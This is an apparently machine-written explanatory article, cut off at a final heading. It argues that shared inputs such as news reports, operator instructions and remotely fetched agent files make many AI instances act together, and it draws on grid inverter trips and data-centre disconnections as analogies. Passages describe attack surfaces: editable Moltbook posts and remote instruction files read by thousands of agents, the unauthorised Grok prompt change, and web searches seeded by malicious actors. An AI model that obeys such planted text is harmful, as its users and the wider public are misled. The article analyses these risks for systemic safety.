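# How shared inputs make separate AI instances act together despite different conversations

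## AI instances, their contexts and the inputs they share

Suppose a news site wrongly reports that a strike has closed the port of Rotterdam. Over the next hour, several thousand AI assistants, all copies of the same model, come across the report while working on something else. One is helping a cook plan next week's menu, another is preparing a trader's notes on shipping companies, and others are chasing deliveries or answering students' questions. Each is in a separate conversation and cannot see what the others are doing. Some of them may still do the same thing within the hour, because the same text has entered all of their conversations.

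Electricity grids have produced this kind of unplanned coordination for years, in two forms. Home batteries start charging together when a cheap tariff begins, and solar installations many miles apart switch off together after a single fault on a power line. Assistants reading a news report are in most respects more like the solar installations than the batteries, despite first appearances, because of what is in each copy's context when it responds.

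### Instances and contexts

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer fixes in training. The company offering the model then runs many copies at once. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) distinguish the model, which is the weights alone, from an instance, which is the weights together with the text one copy currently has as input. In practice, an instance is one copy running in one conversation or on one task, so two people who open the same chatbot at the same moment get two instances.

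Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) that go into the model when it produces a response. An instance's context includes the standing instructions of the operator (the business or person who set the assistant up), descriptions of the tools the assistant can use, the conversation so far, saved notes, and any documents it has fetched. The cook's assistant might have forty messages about menus and one news article in its context, while the trader's might have the same article among pages of share prices.

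Instances of one model share the same weights, so they differ only through their contexts and through chance, since the model picks each next word partly at random. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about single cases, such as whether a given player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five separate chains of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to one case came from which chain the instance followed. Two instances can therefore start from the same words and diverge in their reasoning before they answer. The divergence is limited, since answers given after one chain still helped to predict decisions made after another.

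### How outside text gets in

The most familiar route is retrieval, which fetches documents from a search engine or a store and places them in an instance's context. It can bring in news within hours. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC stories to six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The best scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about events the BBC had reported only hours earlier. False stories can reach instances the same way. In AFP's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, warns that chatbots now draw on live web searches which "malign actors" sometimes seed on purpose.

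An instance with access to search doesn't always use it. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the event and got some wildly inaccurate answers, including a denial that it had happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) uses the test to show the gap between being able to search and actually searching. In the Rotterdam case, some assistants that could have found the report will therefore answer from training alone.

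Memory can also carry inputs into conversations, but more slowly. Many agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) write notes to a file and load them later. An assistant that noted the port closure on Monday could load that note into a new conversation on Thursday, after the news site had corrected the story. Some agents also load the same file at the start of every session. Those built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, read one that describes their personality and values, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*.

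Agents also fetch text on a schedule, without being asked. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, an OpenClaw agent wakes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour in some set-ups, and receives a prompt telling it to read a checklist file and "follow it strictly". Each user keeps a separate checklist, but the installation text for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, had each agent add the same instruction: every four hours or more, fetch one file from Moltbook's website and follow it. At the time, the site showed 32,912 agents. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) warned of the risk if the site's owner turned malicious or an intruder got in.

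Agents on Moltbook also read a common feed of posts. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reported that outsiders could edit posts that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook had fixed the flaw by 1 February.

However a text reaches an instance, that instance may never see the original wording. Anthropic describes systems in which a helper agent reads tens of thousands of tokens and passes on a summary of one or two thousand. It also describes systems that condense a long conversation when it nears the model's context limit. One assistant may therefore have the whole Rotterdam article in its context, while another has only a single sentence from a helper's summary.

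### A tariff, a line fault and a news report

Take a tariff under which electricity turns cheap at 11 p.m. Every home battery on the tariff receives the same price schedule, and if its software is set to begin charging as soon as the price drops, every battery begins at 11. This is an identical signal: one message that every receiver gets in the same form. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, works out what it does to the neighbourhood transformer. With *X* batteries each charging at power *p*, the load becomes

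*C* = *B* + *Xp*,

where *B* is what the neighbourhood draws at that hour anyway. In Hirth's base case fifty batteries of 4 kW sit behind one transformer, so the fleet adds 200 kW for a little over two hours. If that is more than the gap between *B* and the old evening peak, the tariff has created a new peak. Nothing in the formula spreads the charging out, because nothing about one household gives its battery a reason to wait while the next one starts.

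Electric cars on timers show the same jump. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews an Australian simulation in which a fleet of 1,000 cars had a peak of 3,688 kW when charging was timed to the start of the cheap period, against 871 kW on a flat tariff. The effect depends on a price that doesn't respond to the cars' demand. In the paper's own simulation, where half of households charged a car in response to the price, the local peak rose by 260% (after allowing for the extra electricity used) when prices were fixed in advance, but by only 5% when heavy charging raised the price and shifted some cars to other hours.

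When lightning short-circuits a transmission line, the voltage dips across a whole region, most deeply near the short circuit. Each solar inverter, the device that converts a panel's output into grid current, measures the voltage at its own site and either keeps running or shuts down according to its own settings. The short circuit is a common disturbance, meaning one event that reaches many receivers in different strengths or forms. Many inverters may shut down at once without anyone sending them a message.

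A shared input is content that enters the contexts of many instances, whatever else those contexts contain. An example is a news report that appears in thousands of conversations.

| | Identical signal | Common disturbance | Shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Cheap tariff from 11 p.m. | Voltage dip after a line fault | False report of a port closure |
| What arrives | The same price everywhere | A deep dip at some sites, a shallow one at others | The full article, a snippet or a summary; in many contexts, nothing |
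| What settles the response | The price | The local dip and the device's settings | The text together with the rest of the context |

The news report resembles the line fault, and differs from the tariff, in two ways. Its strength varies, since a full article with quotations from dockworkers is likely to count for more than half a sentence in a summary. Its effect also depends on the state of the receiver. In a small demonstration of this, Suzgun and colleagues report in their account for Stanford HAI that chatbots became much less reliable whenever the premise of a question was slightly wrong. The chatbots had access to the same day's news, but the wording of the user's question changed how they interpreted it.

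Unlike a voltage dip, which reaches every inverter in the region within a fraction of a second, a web page reaches only the instances that fetch it, and only when they fetch it. A text is closer to the tariff than to the fault in that it doesn't fade with distance, and the ten-thousandth instance to open the page gets the same sentences as the first. A text's reach (how many instances take it in) and its pull (how far it shifts what they do) therefore need to be measured separately.

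### Reading, believing, acting, and acting at once

A headline about "AI systems all reacting to the same story" could mean that the systems read the same text, believed the same thing, took the same action, or acted at the same time. The examples of the cook and the trader show how each of these can happen without the next.

Both assistants retrieve the Rotterdam report. The cook's assistant looks no further and believes it. The trader's assistant also finds a port authority notice saying that ships are moving normally, so it discounts the story. "Believe" can have a fairly modest meaning for an AI model. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a single number, a degree of confidence, that predicts how the model will answer many differently worded questions about the same fact. For highly capable models, one such number predicted the answers well.

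Evidence is mixed on how often AI assistants believe what they read. NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had already published a correction. The two tests used different claims, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that assistants don't always accept what they retrieve.

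Now let both assistants give the closure the same credence, say 25%. Whether to act on it depends on what a mistake would cost. If missing a real closure is *r* times as costly as reacting to a false one, an assistant that minimises expected cost should react once its confidence passes

1 / (*r* + 1).

For the cook, being caught without fish might be twice as bad as changing the menu unnecessarily. The threshold for acting is then 33%, so the assistant keeps the menu. For the trader, missing a closure might be nine times as bad as selling unnecessarily, so the threshold is 10% and the assistant recommends selling. Smolin and Wilder gave models instructions with these same ratios, among others. Of the three models they compare in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, kept closest to the thresholds the instructions implied. Weaker models strayed further, and often needed higher confidence before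 acting if the prompt framed the choice as a bet. Even if the cook's assistant did act, it would order trout, which wouldn't affect shipping shares.

Two instances can take the same action only if their tasks both allow it. Suppose a second trader's assistant reads the story and also decides to sell. The first trader is at the desk and approves the sale at 10:20. The second has asked for a portfolio review once a day, so that sale goes through the next morning. The two small orders reach the market a day apart, when they might have arrived together and had a larger effect.

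Instances can also start work at the same time when their inputs have no text in common. In the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the time picker for daily tasks defaults to 9:00 a.m. local time, so one user's mail summary and another's software test can easily begin together. Anthropic staggers tasks within Claude Code sessions to keep many of them from calling its servers at the same moment. Most recurring tasks are delayed by up to half the time between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes.

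### Similar behaviour without a shared input

Copies of one model can reach the same conclusion without reading the same text, because the same training shaped how they reason. Agents can also imitate one another, as when one agent on Moltbook reads how another solved a problem and does the same, though a post that thousands of agents read is also a shared input. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine similar reasoning and shared reading separately in simulated markets. They first measure how similarly different models trade, then give every trading agent the same misleading commentary.

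The operator's standing instructions are the extreme case of shared input, because every instance receives identical text. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a question about a baseball player's salary then brought an explanation of "white genocide" in South Africa. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process for edits to the instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The instructions reached all the conversations without each instance having to read a web page,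 but Grok replied only when users wrote to it, so the same action was spread over hours.

Identical text doesn't always produce identical action. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. When all four agents were copies of GPT-6 Sol and received identical prompts, they were unanimous in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected from independent choices at the same participation rate. Given the same prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash never took part.

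The researchers then added a line to the prompt containing a random 32-digit identifier, the same for all four agents. All four made the same choice 91% of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 88% with Gemini, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. Both models behaved as if they were reading the identifier as a number and taking part when it fell in the lowest third of its range, so agents with the same identifier made the same choice. The group's loss was the squared distance between the share taking part and the target *q* = 1/3. Four independent agents would average a loss of *q*(1 − *q*)/4, or 0.056, while four agents that always made the same choice would average *q*(1 − *q*), or 0.22. With the shared identifier, the measured loss was 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini. When each agent had a different identifier, the same rule led to varied choices, and the loss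 fell back to about the level expected from independent choices.

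## How inverters trip together on one grid fault

Solar panels produce direct current, but the grid carries alternating current, whose voltage swings from positive to negative and back 60 times a second in North America. To keep its output in step with the grid, an inverter uses the voltage at its terminals to calculate the voltage's size, its current point in the swing, and its frequency (the number of full swings per second). Engineers call the control that follows the swing a phase lock loop.

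The inverter's protection settings also use these measurements. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, describes three operating modes in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). In continuous operation, the inverter feeds current into the grid. In momentary cessation, it stops feeding current but stays connected, usually because the voltage has fallen below 90% or risen above 110% of normal. Once the voltage recovers, the inverter typically waits between 50 milliseconds and a second before increasing its output again. A trip is a longer shutdown. The inverter typically checks that voltage and frequency are normal for about five minutes before it restarts, and some trips require a person to reset it.

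A pause and a trip can look the same at first because output falls to zero in both, but the grid goes without the power for longer after a trip. Guttromson and Behnke (2020) explain in *Momentary Cessation* that a paused inverter resumes through its ordinary controls, while a tripped one comes back well after the grid has recovered from the fault. Some manufacturers called a pause "ride through", although grid engineers normally use that term for a device that keeps working during a disturbance.

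### The Blue Cut fire

At 10:36 a.m. on 16 August 2016, a wildfire started in the Cajon Pass in southern California and moved towards a corridor of five high-voltage lines. By the end of the day it had caused 15 faults, or short circuits, on the lines. The fault at 11:45 a.m. connected two of the three conductors of a 500 kV line. Protective equipment disconnected the line after two and a half cycles, about 42 milliseconds, which is normal.

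During those 42 milliseconds, the voltage dipped and its smooth wave became distorted. The wave also jumped to a different point in its cycle, which engineers call a phase jump. The jump gets smaller with electrical distance from the fault, so its size varied between solar plants in different places.

Some inverters calculated the grid's frequency from a very short stretch of this distorted wave. A simplified formula shows how that can go wrong. If the wave jumps by Δ*φ* degrees during a measurement lasting Δ*t* seconds, the apparent frequency is

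*f* = 60 + Δ*φ* / (360 × Δ*t*).

A backward jump of 10.8 degrees during a 10-millisecond measurement gives a reading of 57 Hz, even if the grid is still running at 60 Hz. Averaged over a full second, the same jump gives 59.97 Hz. Real controls are more complicated, but in them too, a shorter measurement makes a harmless jump look more like a drop in frequency.

The affected inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below, but the western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. When manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model calculated a frequency very close to 57 Hz. Allen Schriver of the North American Generator Forum, a group for power plant owners, notes in ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* that inverter controls could stop output before the grid's protection had time to clear the fault.

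The grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, although the fault itself had not cut power to any solar plant. The false frequency reading caused about 700 MW of the loss. Inverters that paused because of low voltage accounted for about 450 MW. Another 100 MW or so came from inverters that began to pause and then tripped on excess current on the panel side, for reasons the manufacturers hadn't yet established. The total may be too low, because the utility's monitoring system took a reading only about once every four seconds and could miss a brief pause.

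The inverters that had paused took about two minutes to return to their earlier output, and about two thirds of the lost generation was back within five minutes. Three plants that had together lost 400 MW stayed down until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to hold back.

### Why different waveforms produced the same response

A trip setting tests only whether a measurement is past a limit, so differences between sites matter only when they put some sites on the other side of that limit. Suppose one inverter near the fault calculates a frequency of 52 Hz and another, farther away, calculates 56.9 Hz. With a limit of 57 Hz, both shut down completely. Similarly, voltages of 60% and 85% of normal both lead to a pause if the limit is 90%.

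For a large group to stop together, many inverters also need similar limits. In southern California, much of the similarity came from a NERC standard, PRC-024-2, which listed frequencies of 57 Hz and below in the western grid under "instantaneous trip". The standard allowed a plant to disconnect at those frequencies if its equipment needed protection, but many manufacturers thought it required them to disconnect. Many had also taken default settings from an older standard for small generators on local distribution lines, where engineers worried more about equipment staying on when it shouldn't.

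A shared limit doesn't make inverters trip at every fault. All 15 faults that day had roughly the same strength and duration, but only four reduced the grid's solar output. The largest loss followed the short circuit between two conductors, a type of fault that makes the phase jump bigger. The other three followed short circuits between one conductor and the ground, and the grid lost 311, 234 and 30 MW. Those three losses might have been larger if the 400 MW at the three plants had been running again. Once the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found more cases, and NERC had listed eleven by May 2017.

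### The Canyon 2 fire

After NERC sent an alert to plant owners in June 2017, their replies showed that more than 6,200 MW of solar capacity, or 37% of the capacity they reported on, was susceptible to the false frequency reading. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the western grid's regional reliability body, WECC, traces the problem to one manufacturer. By 9 October 2017, that manufacturer had added a delay to frequency trips on over 97% of its inverters on California's main transmission grid.

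On that day, the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults about 30 miles east of Los Angeles, just over two minutes apart. Solar output fell by 682 MW after the first and by 937 MW after the second. Six plants accounted for most of the loss. No inverter tripped on frequency during either fault, so the change had apparently worked.

Voltage spikes lasting less than a quarter of a cycle (about 4 milliseconds) caused most of the inverter trips this time. In a recording that NERC and WECC use as an illustration, the voltage stayed above 120% of its normal peak for only 1.3 milliseconds. PRC-024-2 allows a plant to trip immediately at 120%, but that limit applies to an average over the wave. Some inverters compared it with the raw voltage at each instant, so a spike that hardly changed the average could shut them down.

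Every response to the investigators' questions showed that the voltage settings came from the curve in PRC-024-2. Some respondents still believed the standard required a plant to trip outside the curve, even though NERC had tried to correct that reading after Blue Cut. The manufacturer had removed one shared trigger, but the voltage settings taken from the standard remained as a second.

The inverters' pauses may have helped cause the spikes. Many of the affected plants have capacitor banks, which support the voltage inside the plant while the inverters are running. When a fault ends, the grid voltage returns almost at once, but a paused inverter takes another cycle or two to resume. The inverters recorded much higher voltages than instruments at the plant's connection to the grid. NERC and WECC therefore suspected that the capacitors pushed the voltage inside the plant too high before the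 inverters resumed. They recommended detailed simulations because the causes were not well understood.

Plants also recovered in different ways. Some returned to full output within five seconds. At others, a controller for the whole plant slowed the inverters' recovery by applying a limit meant for ordinary changes in output. One manufacturer's inverters treated current flowing backwards into the panels as a serious fault that someone had to reset by hand, and these stayed off for an average of 81 minutes.

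### Odessa and south-western Utah

The first widespread loss of this kind in Texas began at a power plant near Odessa on 9 May 2021. A surge arrester, a device that protects equipment against high voltage, failed while the plant was starting up a turbine for tests. Protective equipment cleared the fault within three cycles. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC and the state's regional reliability body, Texas RE, reports losses of 1,112 MW from solar plants, 36 MW from wind farms and 192 MW from the plant where the fault occurred. Some of the solar plants were up to 200 miles away.

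A single fault can lower voltage unevenly across a grid. In the Odessa event, voltage fell to 72% of normal at the station that connects the power plant to the grid, to 84% around Fort Stockton and to 54% near Alpine. In a webinar on the event (2021), NERC reported that the grid operator had identified more than 30 facilities that reduced their output, including 14 solar plants that lost over 10 MW each. Their equipment reacted for several reasons. In some inverters the phase lock loop lost synchronization with the grid's voltage wave, while others tripped on high voltage or had trouble with their plant's controls. The same short fault could therefore set off many inverters through different settings.

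Another fault in June 2021 reduced solar output by 518 MW. On 4 June 2022, a fault at Odessa led to an event that NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* calls "nearly identical" to the one in May 2021. By then, advice on preventing such losses had been available for years. NERC and Texas RE found that most of the owners they spoke to knew about it but had not followed it. Several could not say which equipment their trip settings protected, and said they had chosen the settings to comply with the standard.

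The event in south-western Utah on 10 April 2023 was smaller in megawatts but took out a larger part of the local supply. A fault on a 345 kV line lasted three and a half cycles, and nine solar plants lost 921 MW between them. That was over 57% of what the solar fleet of PacifiCorp, the utility for the area, had been producing. NERC and WECC's *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023) gives the manufacturer and the recorded causes for each plant:

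| Plants | Output lost (MW) | Inverter manufacturer | Recorded causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F | 520 | TMEIC | Brief high voltage and loss of step with the wave; at C and D, also reverse current |
| A | 99 | TMEIC | Excess current |
| G | 45 | TMEIC | Unknown |
| H | 17 | TMEIC | Loss of step with the wave |
| I | 174 | Sungrow | Excess current and a safety function that detects separation from the main grid |
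| B | 66 | Advanced Energy | Unknown |

Seven of the nine plants used inverters from TMEIC, and those seven plants lost 681 MW, about three quarters of the total. This suggests that a shared design contributed, but the table lists only plants that lost output. If TMEIC had also supplied three quarters of the plants that kept running, its inverters would have been no more likely to fail than others.

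The plants' age may be another link, since six of the seven TMEIC plants opened between July and December 2016. NERC had already reported every cause in the table after earlier events. Manufacturers had developed corrections for many of the affected inverters, but nobody had installed them at those plants.

### Inverters that stayed connected

At plant I in Utah, all but two of the inverters had a setting for riding through low and high voltage switched off. Nearly all of those inverters tripped, while the two with the setting on stayed connected but paused their output. All the inverters were at the same plant and went through the same fault, so the setting explains the difference much better than distance from the fault or the strength of the disturbance. Two inverters are a small sample, but the plant's owner reached the same conclusion and planned to enable ride-through on the rest.

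Other equipment in the region came through the same fault without trouble. Just before the fault, wind farms in PacifiCorp's area were producing 1,914 MW and conventional generators 2,577 MW, and NERC and WECC found no abnormal behaviour in either group. Small solar installations on local distribution lines in Utah also showed no noticeable loss. Small installations had shown no noticeable loss during the Blue Cut fire either, when large solar plants on the transmission grid lost nearly 1,200 MW.

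The inverters with the delayed frequency trip are a third case. The Canyon 2 faults, like the worst one at Blue Cut, were short circuits between two conductors, which distort the wave in the way that had produced the false readings a year earlier. The disturbance still reached these inverters, but because of the delay, a misleading reading that lasted a few milliseconds no longer tripped them.

### Data centres that left the grid together

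Devices that use power can disconnect together too. Many data centres monitor the incoming voltage and switch to their own backup supply when it leaves a set range. If many do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and both frequency and voltage rise. The grid operator does not request these disconnections. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, reports that a draft NERC paper calls them "customer-initiated load reduction" events.

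The largest such event so far on the grid run by PJM, the biggest in the United States, took place in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, describes the sequence and gives preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m., part of a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because loose or badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Protective equipment disconnected the line within two to three cycles. It then reconnected the line several times, as designed, in case the fault was temporary. Each attempt failed, and the equipment disconnected the line again.

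According to Dominion's timeline, the first large drop in demand came 24 seconds after the line first opened and was 2,970 MW. A second drop of 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. PJM estimates that roughly 3,800 MW of demand left the grid overall, somewhat less than the two drops combined. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that frequency rose to 60.092 Hz and that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM brought supply and demand back within their permitted limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

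According to PJM, the two drops had different causes. The first group of data centres disconnected in response to the fault. This raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused a second group, which had stayed connected until then, to disconnect as well. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because the second drop also came about ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line.

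PJM had seen two similar events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each of about 1,500 MW. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, thinks the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Bernabeu compared them to wind and solar plants, whose inverters once had settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that in November 2026 NERC and PJM sent the federal regulator separate proposals on reliability requirements for data centres and similar users.

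Planners had not foreseen either kind of event. In an alert on data centres and other computing sites, NERC (2026) says that it has analysed numerous sudden disconnections since 2022 and that current planning studies did not predict them. Guttromson and Behnke report that the western grid's planning models had also shown no loss of large solar plants for faults like those at Blue Cut and Canyon 2. Engineers had developed the standard solar models between 2009 and 2014, before momentary cessation was common in North American inverters, so the models could not represent it properly.

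## When a shared input outweighs differing contexts

The solar plants that shut down during the Blue Cut fire had all measured slightly different disturbances, but most of those differences didn't affect the outcome. One could argue that AI instances should be safe from acting together in this way because they vary far more than inverters do. Each instance has its own context, which changes what it does, so on this argument the actions of separate instances are unrelated and average out in a large population.

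Some differences in context matter much more than others. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles each, as if the writers differed in age, education, social class and location. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for every version. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about paying money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. Changes to the relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, affected the systems' decisions 49 to 387 times as much as changes of style.

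The conclusion still doesn't follow without a further premise, that nothing enters many contexts at once and makes the same action more likely in all of them. Commuters have different reasons for carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home, and on a given morning one commuter's choice has little to do with another's. Over a year, though, their choices vary together, because many more of them carry umbrellas on wet mornings than on dry ones. Instances can likewise choose independently given any one day's news and still act together over the year, because they all receive the same news and it changes from day to day.

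### Reach, pull and timing overlap

The number of instances that act together depends on the shared input's reach, its pull, and timing overlap. Reach is the share of instances that read the input within a given time window. Pull is how much reading the input changes an instance's probability of taking a given action. Timing overlap is the share of affected instances that act within the same short window.

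Suppose 10,000 traders' assistants each have a 1% chance of recommending a sale of shipping shares on an ordinary day. A rumour of a port closure reaches 75% of them and raises a reader's chance of recommending a sale to 80%, so its pull is 79 percentage points. Across all the assistants, the average chance rises by

reach × pull = 0.75 × 79 ≈ 59 points,

which brings it to about 60%, or 6,000 assistants. If they act evenly over 24 hours, about 42 of them act in any ten minutes. If the timing overlap for one ten-minute window is 50%, then 3,000 act in that window.

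Pull is an average, so it can hide opposite reactions. A trader who owns shares in a Rotterdam terminal might sell on the rumour, while one who follows the rival port of Antwerp might buy. Both traders' assistants have responded to the same text, but their orders push different prices in opposite directions.

### How a common push crosses many thresholds

A simple model makes it possible to compare the size of a shared input with the variety of contexts. Let an instance act when

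*s* + *c* > 2,

where *s* is a push that every instance receives from the shared input and *c* is the contribution of the rest of its context. Some contexts favour the action and others discourage it, so let *c* follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The table gives the share of instances that act, and then repeats the calculation for contexts twice as varied.

| Shared push *s* | Share acting, context spread 1 | Share acting, context spread 2 |
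|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |

The contexts don't change from one row to the next. With a spread of 1, the instances differ from one another just as much when 98% of them act as when 2% do. In the 98% case, the push has carried nearly all of them over the threshold.

Doubling the spread of contexts helps a little at the strongest shared input, *s* = 4, where the share of instances that don't act rises from 2% to 16%. It makes no difference at *s* = 2, where half of the instances act either way, and it makes more instances act when there is no shared input. To limit the rise between *s* = 0 and *s* = 4 to 10 percentage points, the spread would have to be about 16. But then 45% of instances would act even with no shared input, so whether an instance acts would be close to a coin toss.

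A context can help more by weakening the push itself, as the port authority's notice did for the trader's assistant in the Rotterdam case. If half of the instances had a notice that completely cancelled a push of 4, only 50% of the population would act, even with a context spread of 1. That is a much larger reduction than doubling the spread achieves, but it requires the notice to reach half of the instances before they act.

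### A rumour on one day in a hundred

Shared inputs that strongly influence behaviour may be rare, which makes them easy to miss. Suppose the rumour in the example of 10,000 assistants appears on one day in 100. On each of the other 99 days, every assistant independently has a 1% chance of acting, so 100 act, give or take 10. On the day of the rumour, about 6,000 act.

Over all days together, an assistant acts with an average probability of

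*p̄* = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0159.

The pairwise correlation between two assistants is the variance that comes from the changing day, divided by the whole variance of one assistant's yes-or-no action:

*ρ* = (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.59²) / (0.0159 × 0.9841) ≈ 0.22.

Someone who knew only the average and assumed the assistants acted independently would expect about 159 of them to act each day, give or take 13, and would think 6,000 was impossible.

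A test on ordinary days would support that mistaken view, because it would correctly find zero correlation on those days. Even a 30-day test has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of including no rumour day. To measure the correlation in a reasonable time, a tester would have to put the rumour into the contexts on purpose.

### What a larger population cannot average away

Ross and colleagues derive the general rule behind this example. They split each trading agent's action into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders of *N* agents each have variance *σ*² and an average pairwise correlation *ρ*, then the variance of their average is

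(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The left-hand term shrinks as the population grows, but the right-hand term, called the correlation floor, stays the same size because it doesn't contain *N*. With *σ*² = 1 and *ρ* = 0.22, the variance is 0.228 for 100 agents and 0.220 for 10,000.

To estimate the floor for real models, Ross and colleagues gave seven of them the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, about half the original. This estimate is probably too high for instances in separate conversations, because all seven models read identical scenarios. They also averaged five answers from each model per scenario, which removed some of the randomness that would make single instances differ.

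The correlation can come from several places, so Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into three:

remainder = family-shared part + population-shared part + individual part.

The family-shared part comes from training and design shared by models in one family. The population-shared part comes from circumstances that affect every agent. The individual part is specific to one agent. If these parts have variances *a*, *b* and *e*, the correlation between two agents is (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *e*) if they are from the same family and *b*/(*a* + *b* + *e*) if they are from different families.

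If *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, a large population from one family has a correlation of 0.5. Dividing it equally among five families lowers the average to 0.26, and adding more families brings it closer to 0.2 but never below. Mixing families reduces similarities in how the models learned to respond, but it doesn't change the population-shared part, because models from five different companies can all retrieve the same false report. In their market simulations, Ross and colleagues treat misleading commentary given to every agent as a large shock to this part. Shared conditions other than text can also contribute to it. Their simulated traders all began with the same portfolios, so they tended to run out of cash or shares at similar moments.

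Mixing model families may achieve even less than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that what models in one family share is unrelated to what models in another share. In the 64 scenarios, two models from the same provider were not significantly more correlated than two from different providers. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, regardless of provider. With only 21 pairs from seven models, the test could easily have missed a family effect, but it gives little reason to expect much benefit from buying models from several companies.

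### The effective number of instances

The floor is easier to grasp as a number of independent instances. Setting the variance of the average equal to *σ*²/*N*<sub>eff</sub> gives

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people in clusters, because neighbours tend to be alike. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the correction to five AI models that voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The models' answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so five votes carried as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

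Modest correlations have large effects in big populations. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* reports an average correlation of 0.04 between trading agents that retrieved no documents in common, and 0.41 between agents that retrieved all the same ones. A population of 10,000 is equivalent to about 25 independent instances at the lower correlation and 2.4 at the higher one. Adding another 10,000 would hardly change either figure, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation.

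Groups of different models have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models that judged the same items were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could have exceeded about 2.6. Five of the nine provided 90% of what the whole panel did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three forecasting models and estimated that they were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. At that correlation, the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of them.

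In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents, mostly copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on 50 questions. The results clustered at two extremes, with all ten agents right or all ten wrong. If each agent had independently been right 44% of the time, such unanimous results would have occurred on about one question in 300. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), citing research on prediction markets, reports that ten forecasters trained on human preferences are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

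The effective number is an average over many occasions, so it can be misleading about any one of them. In the rumour example, a correlation of 0.22 makes 10,000 assistants equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. But on 99 days out of 100 the assistants behave as if they were all independent, and on the remaining day 6,000 of them do the same thing.

### Whether starting differences fade

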